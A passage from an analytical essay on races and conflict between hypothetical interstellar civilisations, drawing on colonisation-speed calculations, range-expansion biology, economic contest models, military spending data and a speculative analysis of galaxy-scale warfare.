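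This penalty is too small to decide the race, because the reachable universe extends only about 16.5 billion light years. In an infinite universe full of unclaimed resources, it would eventually be decisive. After a trillion trillion light years, the Locusts would be a trillion light years ahead and could have surrounded their rivals.

Shulman also expected the burning to be limited. In the worst case, colonists might dismantle whole solar systems for a tiny chance of reaching the front. The Eudaimonians would join in as long as they gained more resources than they used, but they would have no reason to burn the last sites settled, since there would be nowhere left to go.

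Hanson agreed that a civilisation controlling much of the early frontier could end up with much of the unburned territory. It would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use its sites for other things only once those sites were too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Shulman's argument seems stronger, given how accurately machines can copy instructions. But his calculation covers only the race. If the Eudaimonians then had to use most of their resources to guard what they had won, there might never be a good time to start creating happy lives.

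Sandberg calculated how much a fast settler would need to burn. He assumed that an advanced civilisation could turn matter entirely into energy. If it makes a fraction f of its available mass into probes and uses the rest to launch them, they can reach a speed of

v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. The table applies this formula to a journey of a billion light years, ignoring the expansion of the universe and the fuel needed for braking.

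| Fraction made into probes | Mass used per kilogram of probe | Speed (share of light speed) | Arrival after a light signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 kg | 86.6% | 155 million years |
| 1/5 | 5 kg | 98.0% | 21 million years |
| 1/10 | 10 kg | 99.5% | 5 million years |
| 1/100 | 100 kg | 99.995% | 50,000 years |

A civilisation with no competitors would have little reason to choose the faster speeds in this table, because using ten times as much mass would increase its speed only from 99.5% to 99.995% of light speed. But if a rival were heading for the same galaxy, arriving five million years earlier could decide which of them claimed it.

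Sandberg finds that when two groups start from the same place at the same time and know each other's plans, the one with more resources can beat the other to every destination by sending the same probes slightly faster. If the weaker group concentrated on a few targets, the stronger could shift its resources in response. The weaker group would therefore have its best chance through secrecy and surprise.

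Physical limits eventually stop extra fuel from making a probe faster. Even at 87% of light speed, the thin gas between the stars would deliver about 46 kilowatts per square metre to the front of a probe, and a collision with a large enough grain of dust could destroy it. Braking from 94% of light speed with an ideal engine would require a probe to set out with nearly six times the mass it was meant to deliver.

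Sandberg calculates that, within these limits, the mass of one solar system could power the launch of more than 5,000 tonnes of probes towards each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe, at about 96% of light speed. He concludes that powering a very fast expansion would take only a tiny part of the resources it could reach.

The first exception is a route so dangerous that nearly every probe fails. The number of probes needed then rises exponentially with distance and may exceed any budget. The second arises when rivals have already reached the maximum speed. Luck then decides which of them arrives first, so a group can always improve its odds by sending more probes. Hanson's wildfire is most plausible in this situation. A physical speed limit would stop rivals from burning resources for speed, but not necessarily for more chances to win.

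*Relativistic Colonization* argues that the race would be much more destructive. It describes probes that collect matter as they travel and reproduce without stopping. They must accelerate some of that matter to their own speed by throwing the rest backwards, which makes it harder for later travellers to use. The post predicts that uncoordinated colonists would burn much of the reachable universe, perhaps most of it, as rocket fuel. One commenter objected that going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes much more energy for very little gain, and that detours to collect fuel could easily cancel out that gain. The energy needed rises about 3.5 times for less than 1% more speed. The post has no detailed calculation comparable to Sandberg's, so his lower estimate seems more credible for the race itself.

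Burning even a modest amount of resources could be a serious loss. Sandberg cites an argument that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰, because they would be far more useful in the distant future. He also warns that coordination becomes impossible over large distances, so settlers who lost contact before agreeing on good rules could waste a great deal.

Competition can also reward waiting. On a journey of a billion light years at close to light speed, travelling faster by one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. Rivals might therefore keep doing research until their technology stopped improving, although the weaker side would be tempted to leave early and in secret.

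A group may also do better by expanding nearby first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends a probe that takes 240 years to reach a destination 200 light years away. A weaker group leaving directly would need 361 years, but if it first gathers resources from its neighbourhood, it can get there in as little as 214. It will arrive before the stronger group if it spends between 7 and about 40 years gathering them. The stronger group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby resources itself. Controlling nearby resources can therefore matter even in a race for distant territory. Sandberg doesn't account for what this control would require, because he assumes that nobody would try to seize resources their owner could destroy first.

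### Evidence from living frontiers

Organisms spreading into new territory offer a partial test of Hanson's picture. Biologists expect spatial sorting at the edge of an expanding range. As *Immune and environment-driven gene expression during invasion* explains, the fastest individuals arrive first and can breed only with one another. Their offspring therefore tend to be fast too, even if speed gives them no other advantage.

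Cane toads in Australia are a well-known case. *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations* reports that people shipped 101 toads from Hawai'i in 1935 and released thousands of their offspring in Queensland to control pests. The toads have since spread across the tropical north, and toads at the western front disperse much faster than toads in areas colonised long ago. Brown and Shine (2014), in *Immune Response Varies with Rate of Dispersal in Invasive Cane Toads*, say that toads at the front can probably travel more than 50 kilometres a year.

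Much of this difference seems to be inherited, because many of the traits that help toads disperse also appear in offspring raised under identical conditions. *Is the behavioural divergence between range-core and range-edge populations of cane toads* reports that toads at the front are also more exploratory and willing to take risks, although earlier studies had not tested whether they inherit this behaviour. If they do, selection for expansion would also favour a simple kind of exploration.

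The toads' immune systems provide a rough analogy for defence. An animal at the front may have left many of its parasites behind, so it might do better to put its energy into moving than into immunity. Brown and Shine radio-tracked toads for a week and tested the 24 they recaptured on time. These had moved between 35 and 3,506 metres. Toads that had moved farther had blood that was worse at killing one of two kinds of bacteria, and their blood cells were less active in engulfing foreign particles. But their skin swelled more in response to an injected irritant, so not all of their defences were weaker. All the toads came from one population, eight years after the front had passed, and the exertion of moving may itself have caused the differences.

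Comparisons between the two ends of the range are no clearer. Selechnik, West and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of invasion history on physiological responses to immune system activation*, describe an earlier experiment in which the captive-raised offspring of toads from the front had stronger bacteria-killing and engulfing responses than the offspring of Queensland toads. In their own experiment, they took ten wild females from each end and injected half of them with a bacterial toxin. The toxin increased the engulfing response about equally in both populations, but with only five toads in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

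*Increased immune marker variance in a population of invasive birds* cites another study, which found lower overall immune investment in toads at the front. The toad evidence therefore supports Hanson's prediction about speed much better than it supports the idea that frontier life relaxes defence. Immune investment is also an imperfect analogy for a civilisation's defence of its boundary against other civilisations, because an immune system protects an animal from parasites and infections.

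Laboratory experiments make it easier to separate evolution from other causes. Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, released flour beetles into rows of small boxes of flour connected by holes. They started 60 populations of 20 beetles each, lost three to accidents, and let the rest spread for eight generations. In about half, they randomly shuffled the beetles among the boxes every generation, keeping the number in each box the same, so that the fastest beetles couldn't gather at the front.

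The unmixed populations spread 6% faster on average. At low density, descendants of beetles from the front were 92% more likely to leave their starting box than descendants of beetles from the original settlement. However, their populations grew about 10% more slowly than those of the mixed beetles. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues suspect that harmful genes had become common at the front by chance, because so few beetles founded each new population there.

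Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, ran a similar experiment with bean beetles in rows of dishes containing black-eyed peas. They compared nine mixed populations with nine unmixed ones. After ten generations, the unmixed populations had spread 8.9% farther on average, while their reproductive rate at low density had not changed. Their speeds also varied 41 times as much between populations, and the two slowest populations were both unmixed.

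Chance could be just as important at a cosmic frontier. If only one seed per site survives, every new colony has a single founder, and whatever else that founder carries spreads with it. Machines could avoid accumulating copying errors, but a lineage might still reach the front by luck and bring unusual values with it. *Evolution is more repeatable in the introduction than range expansion phase*, a later study of flour beetles, also found that evolution is less predictable while a population is spreading than when it first adapts to a new place.

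The effect of evolution on the speed of a population's spread also depends on the landscape. Williams, Kendall and Levine (2016), in *Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes*, grew the small plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* in 80 rows of pots, starting each row with an equal mix of 14 genetic types. They let the mix evolve in half of the rows and, in the others, replaced the seedlings every generation with a fresh sample of the original mix. The gaps between pots ranged from zero to 12 times the average distance a seed travelled.

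After six generations, the evolving plants in the rows without gaps had spread 11% farther than the non-evolving plants, a difference that could plausibly have been due to chance. In the rows with the widest gaps, they had spread three times as far. Evolution also made the plants' results more consistent, whereas it had made the beetles' results less consistent. Ochocki and Miller suggest this is because the plants mostly fertilise themselves, so the fastest type can take over the front without mixing its genes with those of others. Probes that copy themselves exactly would resemble the plants more than the beetles in this respect.

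These experiments lasted only six to ten generations and relied on variation already present at the start. The effects can be much larger over a longer period. Williams and colleagues note that the cane toads' rate of spread has increased sixfold since they arrived in Australia.

The plant experiment also suggests that competition can matter at the front. Plants there became better competitors in every type of landscape, including the ones without gaps. Williams and colleagues explain that competitive ability matters most where the gaps are wide, because a population usually has to become crowded before any of its seeds get across. Plants that produce the most seeds when crowded therefore have an advantage even at the front. Stars are also separated by wide gaps, and a colony in Hanson's model has to grow for a long time before it can launch. Hanson treats each colony as a single decision-maker,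 but if several factions shared a star system, they might have to compete for its resources before any of them could leave.

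## How much rivals spend on fighting over what is already held

Once the empty sites run out, rivals have to compete for what others already hold. Economists model this as a contest, in which everyone spends resources to improve their chance of winning and nobody gets the spending back. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, trace the idea to Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1954 modelled the choice between producing and grabbing. Other economists largely ignored it for decades because their standard theory assumes that property is safe.

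The models are exact about what follows from their assumptions, but how well those assumptions describe animals or states is a separate question.

### Tullock's contest

The usual starting point is a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980 to study lobbying. Suppose n rivals compete for a prize worth V. Rival i spends xᵢ, and its chance of winning is

pᵢ = xᵢᵐ / Σⱼ xⱼᵐ

where the sum runs over all the rivals. We can also read pᵢ as the share of a territory that rival i ends up with. The number m measures how decisive spending is. A rival that spends twice as much as its only opponent wins 59% of the time if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1, and 80% if m is 2.

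Each rival wants to maximise pᵢV − xᵢ, its expected winnings minus its spending. If m = 1 and total spending is S, one more unit of spending raises a rival's chance of winning by (S − xᵢ)/S². It will keep adding units until the last one brings in exactly what it costs, so (S − xᵢ)V/S² = 1. If the rivals are all alike, S is n times x, and solving for x gives (n − 1)V/n². The same steps for other values of m give

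x = m(n − 1)V/n²

At the Nash equilibrium, no rival could do better by changing only its own spending. When m = 1, two rivals each spend a quarter of the prize's value, so together they spend half of it. Ten rivals each spend only 9%, but together they spend 90%.

*Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests* (Leininger, 2008) shows that this equilibrium exists only if m is no greater than n/(n − 1), where n is the number of rivals. The limit is 2 with two rivals, but only about 1.11 with ten. Above it, rivals who followed the formula would each spend more than they expected to win, so each would prefer to stay out. But they can't all stay out, because any one of them could then take the prize by spending almost nothing, so they have to make their spending unpredictable.

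### What selection adds

The rivals in Tullock's model care only about their own gains. If a civilisation has few competitors, selection can also reward it for making them worse off.

Suppose two civilisations compete for a prize worth 100, with m = 1, and each spends 25. Each expects to win 50, for a net gain of 25. If one raises its spending to 35, its own net gain falls to about 23, so a purely self-interested civilisation wouldn't do it. But the other's net gain falls further, to about 17, which leaves the aggressor richer than its only competitor. If relative wealth determines who fills the region later, aggression will spread.

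Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can invade. The original definition assumed an infinite population, in which harming one opponent does nothing for the individual that causes the harm. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended it to small populations, where a newcomer invades if it does better than the others do in its presence. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, applied this definition to Tullock's model. If the whole population takes part in the contest, the stable level of spending is

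x = mV/n

Together the rivals then spend mV, however many of them there are. At m = 1 they spend as much as the prize is worth. In the example above, both civilisations would spend 50 and gain nothing. If one of them spent a different amount x, it would end up behind its rival by (x − 50)²/(x + 50), which is positive whether x is above or below 50. If m is slightly above 1, the rivals spend more than the prize is worth.

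The effect shrinks quickly when contestants are drawn from a larger population. For contests among n rivals from a population of N, Leininger gives the stable level as N/(N − 1) times the Nash level. The table applies this to two-rival contests with m = 1.

| Size of the population | Share of the prize burned |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 10 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 50.05% |

So the result depends on which civilisations are competing for a place in the future. If thousands of them compete for shares of a whole galaxy, weakening one neighbour helps all the others about as much as it helps the aggressor, and selection adds almost nothing to ordinary self-interest. But a civilisation that collapses would probably lose its stars to its neighbours, and it might have only a handful of neighbours. The small-population result could therefore apply even in a crowded galaxy.

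Selection could produce the same behaviour by changing what rivals want. In one of Leininger's examples, a selfish player, who cares only about its own gain, competes with a spiteful one, who cares about the difference between their gains. The selfish player spends two-ninths of the prize and the spiteful one four-ninths, and the spiteful player's net gain is twice as large. If both had been selfish, the spiteful player would have gained slightly more and its opponent much more. But in a very large population, selfishness is stable. Konrad and Morath (2013) find in *Evolutionary determinants of war* that selection in small groups, such as neighbouring countries, also makes players reject some peaceful divisions that self-interested ones would accept.

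There are reasons to doubt that real rivals would spend this much. Sano (2009) argues in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests* that the imitation supposed to lead to overspending is implausible, because it can require players to accept avoidable losses. A civilisation that lost resources in every contest would also be an easy target for one that had stayed out.

In *Is it really Overdissipation?*, Leininger (2019) defends the heavy spending that selection favours and disputes calling it overdissipation. In nature, he argues, a prize comes at the expense of those who don't win it. If the loser of a two-sided contest has to hand over V to the winner, the difference between winning and losing is 2V, and a self-interested player would spend as much as selection favours in the ordinary contest. Measured against that difference, rivals never overspend. This describes conquest well, since one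 side gains the territory the other loses. But it changes only how overspending is measured, not the amount of resources used up on weapons.

*Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018) cites several experiments in which people overspent in laboratory contests. It also cites one that identified impulsiveness as the most important cause, so the laboratory results are weak evidence for the evolutionary explanation. In the paper's own model, joining a contest has a fixed cost, and selection makes rivals join more often as well as spend more. They can therefore spend more than the prize is worth even when m is below 1.

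### Guns and butter

The prize in Tullock's contest is fixed, and the money for fighting comes from somewhere outside the model. A civilisation would have to pay for its weapons out of the resources it was trying to protect. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a second model that includes this choice. Two sides each have resources R, which they can turn into "guns" or into useful output, "butter". They then fight over all the butter, with the same formula deciding who wins. In equilibrium, each devotes to guns a share of its resources equal to

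m/(m + 1)

Rivals spend half of their resources on fighting at m = 1 and about 9% at m = 0.1. Cheap, decisive weapons make both sides poorer, because each has to match the other and neither gains any advantage.

In this model, two equally productive sides make the same number of guns even if one is richer. Suppose one has 100 units of resources and the other 50, with m = 1. Each puts 37.5 units into guns, which is 75% of the poor side's resources but only 37.5% of the rich side's. They have equal chances of winning the remaining 75 units of butter, so each expects to get 37.5. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this tendency the paradox of power. The poor side gives up little by arming, because most of the butter it might win comes from its rival's production.

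If this held between interstellar civilisations, winning the race for unclaimed territory would be worth less than it seems, since poorer latecomers could take back much of the difference by specialising in war. But the result depends heavily on its assumptions. When the poor side has less than a third of the rich side's resources (still at m = 1), it can't match its rival's fighting effort even by devoting everything to it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that the result may fail if the two sides' products are more useful in combination. Papazyan (2026) models lineages that build up power over time and finds that in large societies a few of them generally end up with the power and resources. Over millions of years, accumulated power seems more relevant than a single round of arming, so I would not expect the paradox to protect small civilisations for long.

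Productivity can be a handicap, because a side that is very good at producing goods gives up more of them for each weapon it makes. It may therefore arm less and end up with the smaller share of what is contested. A civilisation whose discoveries improved its farms but not its weapons might become more tempting to attack while being no better able to defend itself.

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer also asked when such a system could last. He used "anarchy" to mean a situation in which rivals seize and defend resources with no authority above them but still find a stable balance between fighting and producing. He concludes that anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort has strongly diminishing returns (m is low enough) and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it gives way to disorder or to something more organised, such as a hierarchy.

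If weapons are decisive enough to force everyone to spend heavily, they may also be decisive enough to eliminate most of the rivals, which makes a galaxy permanently full of armed equals less likely. But Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, finds the opposite when each side is a group whose members would rather leave the fighting to others. That reluctance limits the group's spending, so anarchy can be stable even when the decisiveness parameter m is above 1. A civilisation run by a single AI might not have this restraint.

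### When a wall is cheaper than a war

In the models so far, the same spending serves for both attack and defence, and neither side has an advantage, though real defenders often do. In *Swords or Plowshares?*, Grossman and Kim (1995) separate offensive weapons from fortifications and examine when a society can reach an equilibrium in which nobody builds offensive weapons and property is completely secure.

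A simplified calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a defender holds territory worth V and spends H on fortifications. A would-be attacker sees them, then spends G on weapons. The offence-defence balance, b, is here the amount an attacker must spend to match one unit of defence. With m = 1, the attacker's expected share of the territory is G/(G + bH).

Suppose a territory is worth V, its defender spends H on defence, and an attacker must spend b units to match each unit of defence. The attacker's first unit of weapons would then gain it V/(bH), and later units would gain less. If the first unit gains no more than 1, it isn't worth buying, so the defender can prevent any attack by spending V/b. When b is 10, for example, that is a tenth of the territory's value. When b is below 2, the defender does better to spend less than V/b and accept some losses.

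| Attack needed to match one unit of defence (b) | Defender's spending, as a share of V | Attacker's spending, as a share of V | Share the defender expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1/2 | 12.5% | 19% | 25% |

Defence spending is highest in the middle of the table, so the argument that civilisations will be heavily fortified works only if the offence-defence balance falls within a fairly narrow range. The physics of interstellar war, discussed in a later section, could put the balance well outside that range in either direction.

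Total spending in the table also falls when attackers become very strong, but only because defenders give up most of what they have. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) uses a different model to argue that a greater attacker advantage can lead to better outcomes, contrary to the usual view among political scientists.

Unlike in Tullock's contest, extra rivals need not increase spending. A wall that deters one potential attacker can also deter ten who each value the territory at V, since none of them gains by attacking alone. But the wall must cover every side from which they could come. An attacker that cares about its relative position is harder to deter, because it counts the defender's loss as a gain. With only two civilisations, this doubles the spending needed for complete safety, while with ten the increase is only 11%.

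These results depend on the attacker seeing the defences before it decides how much to spend. If both sides chose their spending at the same time, a defender with a ninefold advantage would spend 9% of V, the attacker would spend the same, and the defender would expect to keep 90%. Both would still spend little on arms, but the border would never be completely secure.

Fortifications must also last. Grossman later asked why even peaceful settlements of territorial disputes rarely leave the border unfortified. He starts from the premise that both sides must prefer the settlement to war and believe each other's promises not to attack. He says this depends partly on the advantage of striking first and on how quickly fortifications decay or become obsolete. A wall that needs replacing every century would have to be replaced ten million times in a billion years. That needn't take a large share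 of a civilisation's income, but it would be a permanent expense, and one unexpected invention might make all the existing walls useless.

Even effective deterrence can slow growth. In *Predation and Accumulation* (1995), Grossman and Kim follow two dynasties, one of which preys on the other. As the balance between them shifts, the victims eventually build enough fortifications to stop the predation. They then accumulate productive capital more slowly than their ancestors, who had put up with the losses.

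Rivals that avoid war by bargaining may still spend resources on arms. If both sides expect a war to destroy part of the prize, they would both gain by dividing it peacefully, but each will get better terms if it is well armed. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that patience can make war more attractive, because a war may weaken an opponent for good, whereas a settlement leaves it able to make the same demands next year. A civilisation that expected to guard a border for a billion years might think it would use fewer resources by eliminating its neighbour. This is an important qualification when applying these models to very long-lived civilisations, because patience is often thought to favour peace.

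### Sunbirds, seedlings and tree trunks

Animals face a similar trade-off when they defend territory. In 1964 the ornithologist Jerram Brown proposed that they should do so only when they gain more from having a resource to themselves than they lose by keeping others out. Food that is too scarce or scattered isn't worth defending, and when food is very plentiful, an animal gains little by excluding others.

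Frank Gill and Larry Wolf tested this idea in the 1970s on golden-winged sunbirds in Kenya, which defend patches of flowers for their nectar. They estimated that a bird uses about 0.4 kilocalories an hour while sitting, 1 while feeding and 3 while chasing intruders, and that it spends about 0.28 hours a day on chases. Defence therefore uses about 0.73 kilocalories a day more than sitting still for the same time.

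Flowers in a defended patch hold more nectar, so the bird needs less time to feed. If each flower holds two microlitres, the bird must feed for about four hours a day, and if each holds three, for only 2.7. Sitting instead of feeding for those 1.3 hours saves about 0.8 kilocalories, slightly more than defence uses. If defence raised the nectar from four microlitres to six, the bird would save only 0.4 kilocalories and would do better to let the intruders feed.

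On a ten-hour day with the fuller flowers, chasing intruders would take about 3% of the bird's time and 13% of the energy it uses. That is far below what Tullock's contest would suggest for closely matched rivals. One reason may be that most real animal contests are asymmetric, as Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) argued, because the contestants differ in size, weapons or what they stand to gain. Animals can use such a difference to settle a dispute before it escalates. Ownership alone can also settle it, although in the simplest models a rule that owners always give way is equally stable.

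Plants have to divide their resources between growth and defences such as toxins, thorns or tough leaves. In 1985, the ecologists Coley, Bryant and Chapin proposed that species on poor soils should put more into defence, because they grow slowly and a lost leaf is hard to replace. To test this, a 2004 study by Fine, Mesones and Coley moved seedlings of 20 species between fertile clay and poor white sand in the Peruvian Amazon, and protected some of them from insects. With protection, the clay species grew faster than the white-sand species on both soils. Without it, the white-sand species did better on white sand, since they had put more into defence.

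If the analogy holds, running out of empty territory would push civilisations towards defending their boundaries. While empty territory remains, a lineage can replace a lost colony by founding another, but in a full galaxy growth is slow and a lost star may be gone for good. However, the seedlings were defending themselves against animals that ate them, not against competing plants. Limited resources also don't always explain the trade-off between growth and defence. Campos and colleagues showed in 2016 that changing a few genes in *Arabidopsis* let it grow well and resist insects at the same time, which suggests that the trade-off is partly a built-in response that evolution, or an engineer, could alter.

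Plants put more of their resources into competition when they compete for light. A forest whose trees were all half as tall would catch about as much sunlight with much less wood, but a tree that stopped growing early would be shaded by its neighbours. In the terms of Tullock's contest, m is high, because a small advantage in height can bring a large advantage in light. Malhi, Doughty and Galbraith collected measurements from tropical forests in 2011 and found that, on average, about 39% of new growth went into wood. Not all of that wood is due to competition, since a trunk also carries water and lifts leaves and seeds away from some dangers on the ground. Still, this is probably the best biological example of rivals using a large share of their resources to compete for relative position, and it has continued for hundreds of millions of years.

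A trunk helps a tree take light from others as well as keep its own, but however large the trunk grows, the tree's position is never secure. The biological evidence therefore suggests that rivals spend the most on competition where small differences decide the outcome and owners have no advantage. Owners spend much less where they can easily recognise and repel intruders, as sunbirds do.

### What states spend

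States are a closer comparison, because they plan, tax and build weapons. Early modern Europe also had something like selection by persistence. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. During this period, according to the economic historian Philip Hoffman, governments typically spent 40% to 80% of their budgets on the military. In eighteenth-century Britain, the share was 75% to 85%, including interest on debts from earlier wars.

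These budgets were small compared with the economies that paid for them. Britain's military spending was only around a tenth of national income even at the height of its eighteenth-century wars. Rulers spent most of their revenue on war, but they couldn't raise much. A civilisation with complete control over its own machines would have no such limit, so the share of the budget spent on war may be a better guide than the share of national income to what rivals under pressure would do.

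We also can't treat Europe as typical. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* describes research suggesting that military pressure weakened states in nineteenth- and twentieth-century Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa instead of making them better at raising money. On some accounts, rivalry strengthens only states that are already fairly capable or so densely populated that losing territory would be worse than fighting for it.

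Modern states can mobilise far more of their output for war. In 1943 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and Germany each spent roughly 40% to 70% of their national product on the war, close to what the guns-and-butter model predicts at m = 1. But they kept this up for only a few years.

In peacetime, the shares are much lower. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that the world spent $2,887 billion on its militaries in 2025, the highest total it has recorded, but only 2.5% of world output and 6.9% of government spending.

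| Country | Military spending in 2025, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| Mexico | 0.7% |
| China | 1.7% |
| United States | 3.1% |
| Russia | 7.5% |
| Israel | 7.8% |
| Algeria | 8.8% |
| Ukraine | 40% |

Ukraine's share was 3.7% in 2016. Low spending therefore doesn't show that a state would refuse to spend more if its survival were at stake.

The guns-and-butter model predicts 2.5% only if m is about 0.026. A state that spent twice as much as its rival would then win barely more than half the time, which is hard to believe. A more natural explanation is that most of the world's output isn't at stake, because much of a modern economy's income comes from skilled people working together, and an invader would find that income difficult to seize. In the simple contest, two equal states with m = 1 that competed for only 5% of their combined output would each spend 2.5% of their own.

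*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) points out that contest models also leave out the decision to attack. In its model, two equal states can arm until neither could gain enough from a sudden build-up to make war worthwhile, and then stop, because they only need to keep an attack unprofitable, not win a contest every year. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) describes an opposing effect. Weapons make peace more expensive, so a state that arms heavily to deter others has less to lose by going to war, and its neighbours then have to arm more as well.

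More military spending may also buy little safety. Benmelech and Monteiro find that even sharp increases bring only modest gains in deterrence. That would help explain why states at peace don't spend more, but it would also mean that a state already in danger gains little deterrence by spending more.

Trade and politics hold spending down further. *Trade Costs, Conflicts, and Defense Spending* (Seitz, Tarasov and Zakharenko, 2014) estimates a model in which cheaper trade between two countries makes war between them less likely. Both then cut their defence budgets, which lets other countries cut theirs. Tullock was puzzled that lobbyists seemed to waste less than expected. *Where are the Rent Seekers?* supports his explanation that voters hold politicians to account and that members of interest groups leave the lobbying to one another. Taxpayers and soldiers might restrain a state's military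 spending in similar ways.

Several of these restraints would be weaker between the stars. A conqueror with its own machines wouldn't need the labour of the conquered, so it could use nearly all the starlight and raw matter it captured, unless the owner destroyed them first. Trade in goods would be slow and expensive, though information could still be worth exchanging. An automated civilisation might have no taxpayers to object. The share of its wealth open to capture could therefore be much closer to 100% than to 5%, and the 2.5% that states spend today could seriously underestimate what such civilisations would spend on fighting. Deterrence would depend on how much an attacker had to spend to overcome a defended star, rather than on voters or trade.

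## Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space

In the simple deterrence model above, the offence-defence balance determines how much a defender must spend to be safe. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance similarly, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take a territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed there.

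If the ratio is 1,000, keeping a territory safe takes resources equal to 0.1% of the territory's value, compared with half if the ratio is 2. So the physics of attack and defence largely determines whether defending its boundaries takes a small share of a civilisation's resources or is the main thing it does.

### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

Using one fixed ratio assumes that the balance between attack and defence stays the same if both sides double their forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, explain why this is often wrong. A wall along half a border is much less than half as useful as a complete one, because attackers can go round it. France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in its successful invasion in 1940.

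Their model of an invasion has a front with, for example, ten points where an attack might come. The defender doesn't know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates its forces at a few points, as densely as is useful, and loses two units for every defending unit it meets there. One unit is the largest force that fits at a single point. If each side has one unit in total, the formula gives a breakthrough of 0.8 units. The breakthrough is 1.2 units if each side has two or three, and 0.8 again if each has four. If each has five or more, nobody gets through, because the defender is strong enough at every point.

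Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of hacking, where both sides search for flaws in the defender's software and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If there are ten flaws and each side finds five at random, the attacker has 2.5 usable flaws on average. If each side finds all ten, the attacker has none. Extra investment on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

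This reversal depends on the defender eventually being able to cover every route of attack so well that nothing gets through. Missile defence may never reach that point. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target, about one missile in ten gets through. An attack with ten missiles would then land about one hit, and an attack with a thousand would land about 100. The defender can't solve this by filling the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

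Interstellar bombardment looks like the missile case. If a defence stopped a fixed share of incoming weapons, two civilisations that both grew richer would become more dangerous to each other. However, a defender's laser shots would not collide with each other, and the defender could keep firing at the same target for years. That makes complete coverage more plausible than it is for a warship, though the defender would still have to detect every weapon in time.

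### Beams across 2.5 million light years

In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge published an analysis of a hypothetical war between two galaxy-scale civilisations in neighbouring galaxies. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, later presented it in a talk. The galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart, roughly the distance between the Milky Way and Andromeda. The two sides are equally strong, have nothing left to invent and are bound by the known laws of physics. Millidge concludes that a well-prepared defender would have a large advantage. The argument applies well-established physics to machines that nobody has built, and some of its numbers need correcting.

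The attacker's fastest weapon is light. Swarms of collectors around many stars could power lasers aimed at a single spot, delivering perhaps 10³⁵ watts. Overcoming the Earth's gravity takes about 2×10³² joules, so the lasers would destroy the Earth in about two milliseconds, rather than the few microseconds Wiblin gives. Destroying it in a few microseconds would require the whole output of the galaxy, about 400 times as much power. Either way, the Earth would get no warning, because nothing could arrive before the beam.

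An anonymous physics review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, correctly objects that such a beam would spread out on the way, but it overestimates how much. Visible light from a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide would cover a spot about 29 million kilometres across on arrival. Shrinking the spot to a radius of 300 kilometres would take an array about 50 million kilometres wide, a third of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The review's estimate of that width is at least 2,000 times larger. A swarm around a star could form an array of the smaller width, and even the beam from the 1,000-kilometre mirror would carry enough energy to take the Earth apart in about an hour.

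Aiming is a much bigger problem. The attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit. But a space habitat that changed its velocity by one kilometre per second just after the light left could be anywhere in a circle about 33 light years across when the beam arrives (ignoring the gravity of nearby stars).

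In Millidge's scenario, the defender therefore takes its stars apart and gives the hydrogen to billions of mobile habitats on shifting, random orbits, each with enough fuel to run for billions of years. Attacking them would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". This arrangement has drawbacks, especially for minds that need their parts close together.

A rough calculation shows that the fog would be an effective defence. Vaporising a kilogram of rock takes about ten million joules, so an attacker would need the full output of a galaxy like the Milky Way for about 17 million years to burn through a metre of rock everywhere across the face of an equal galaxy. The attacker could start with the most crowded regions, but nearly all its energy would still pass through empty space. To defend itself, each habitat would need only some rock and the fuel to change course.

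Some of the proposed defences are weaker. Millidge also suggested sheltering behind a black hole, but the review points out that the hole's gravity would bend passing light inwards and focus it, so the protected region would extend only a short way behind the hole.

### Projectiles and invasion fleets

Habitats that move are vulnerable to guided weapons. A projectile travelling at 90% of the speed of light needs no explosives, since each kilogram carries as much energy as 28 million tonnes of TNT. With sensors and a small engine, it could select a target near the end of its flight and steer towards it.

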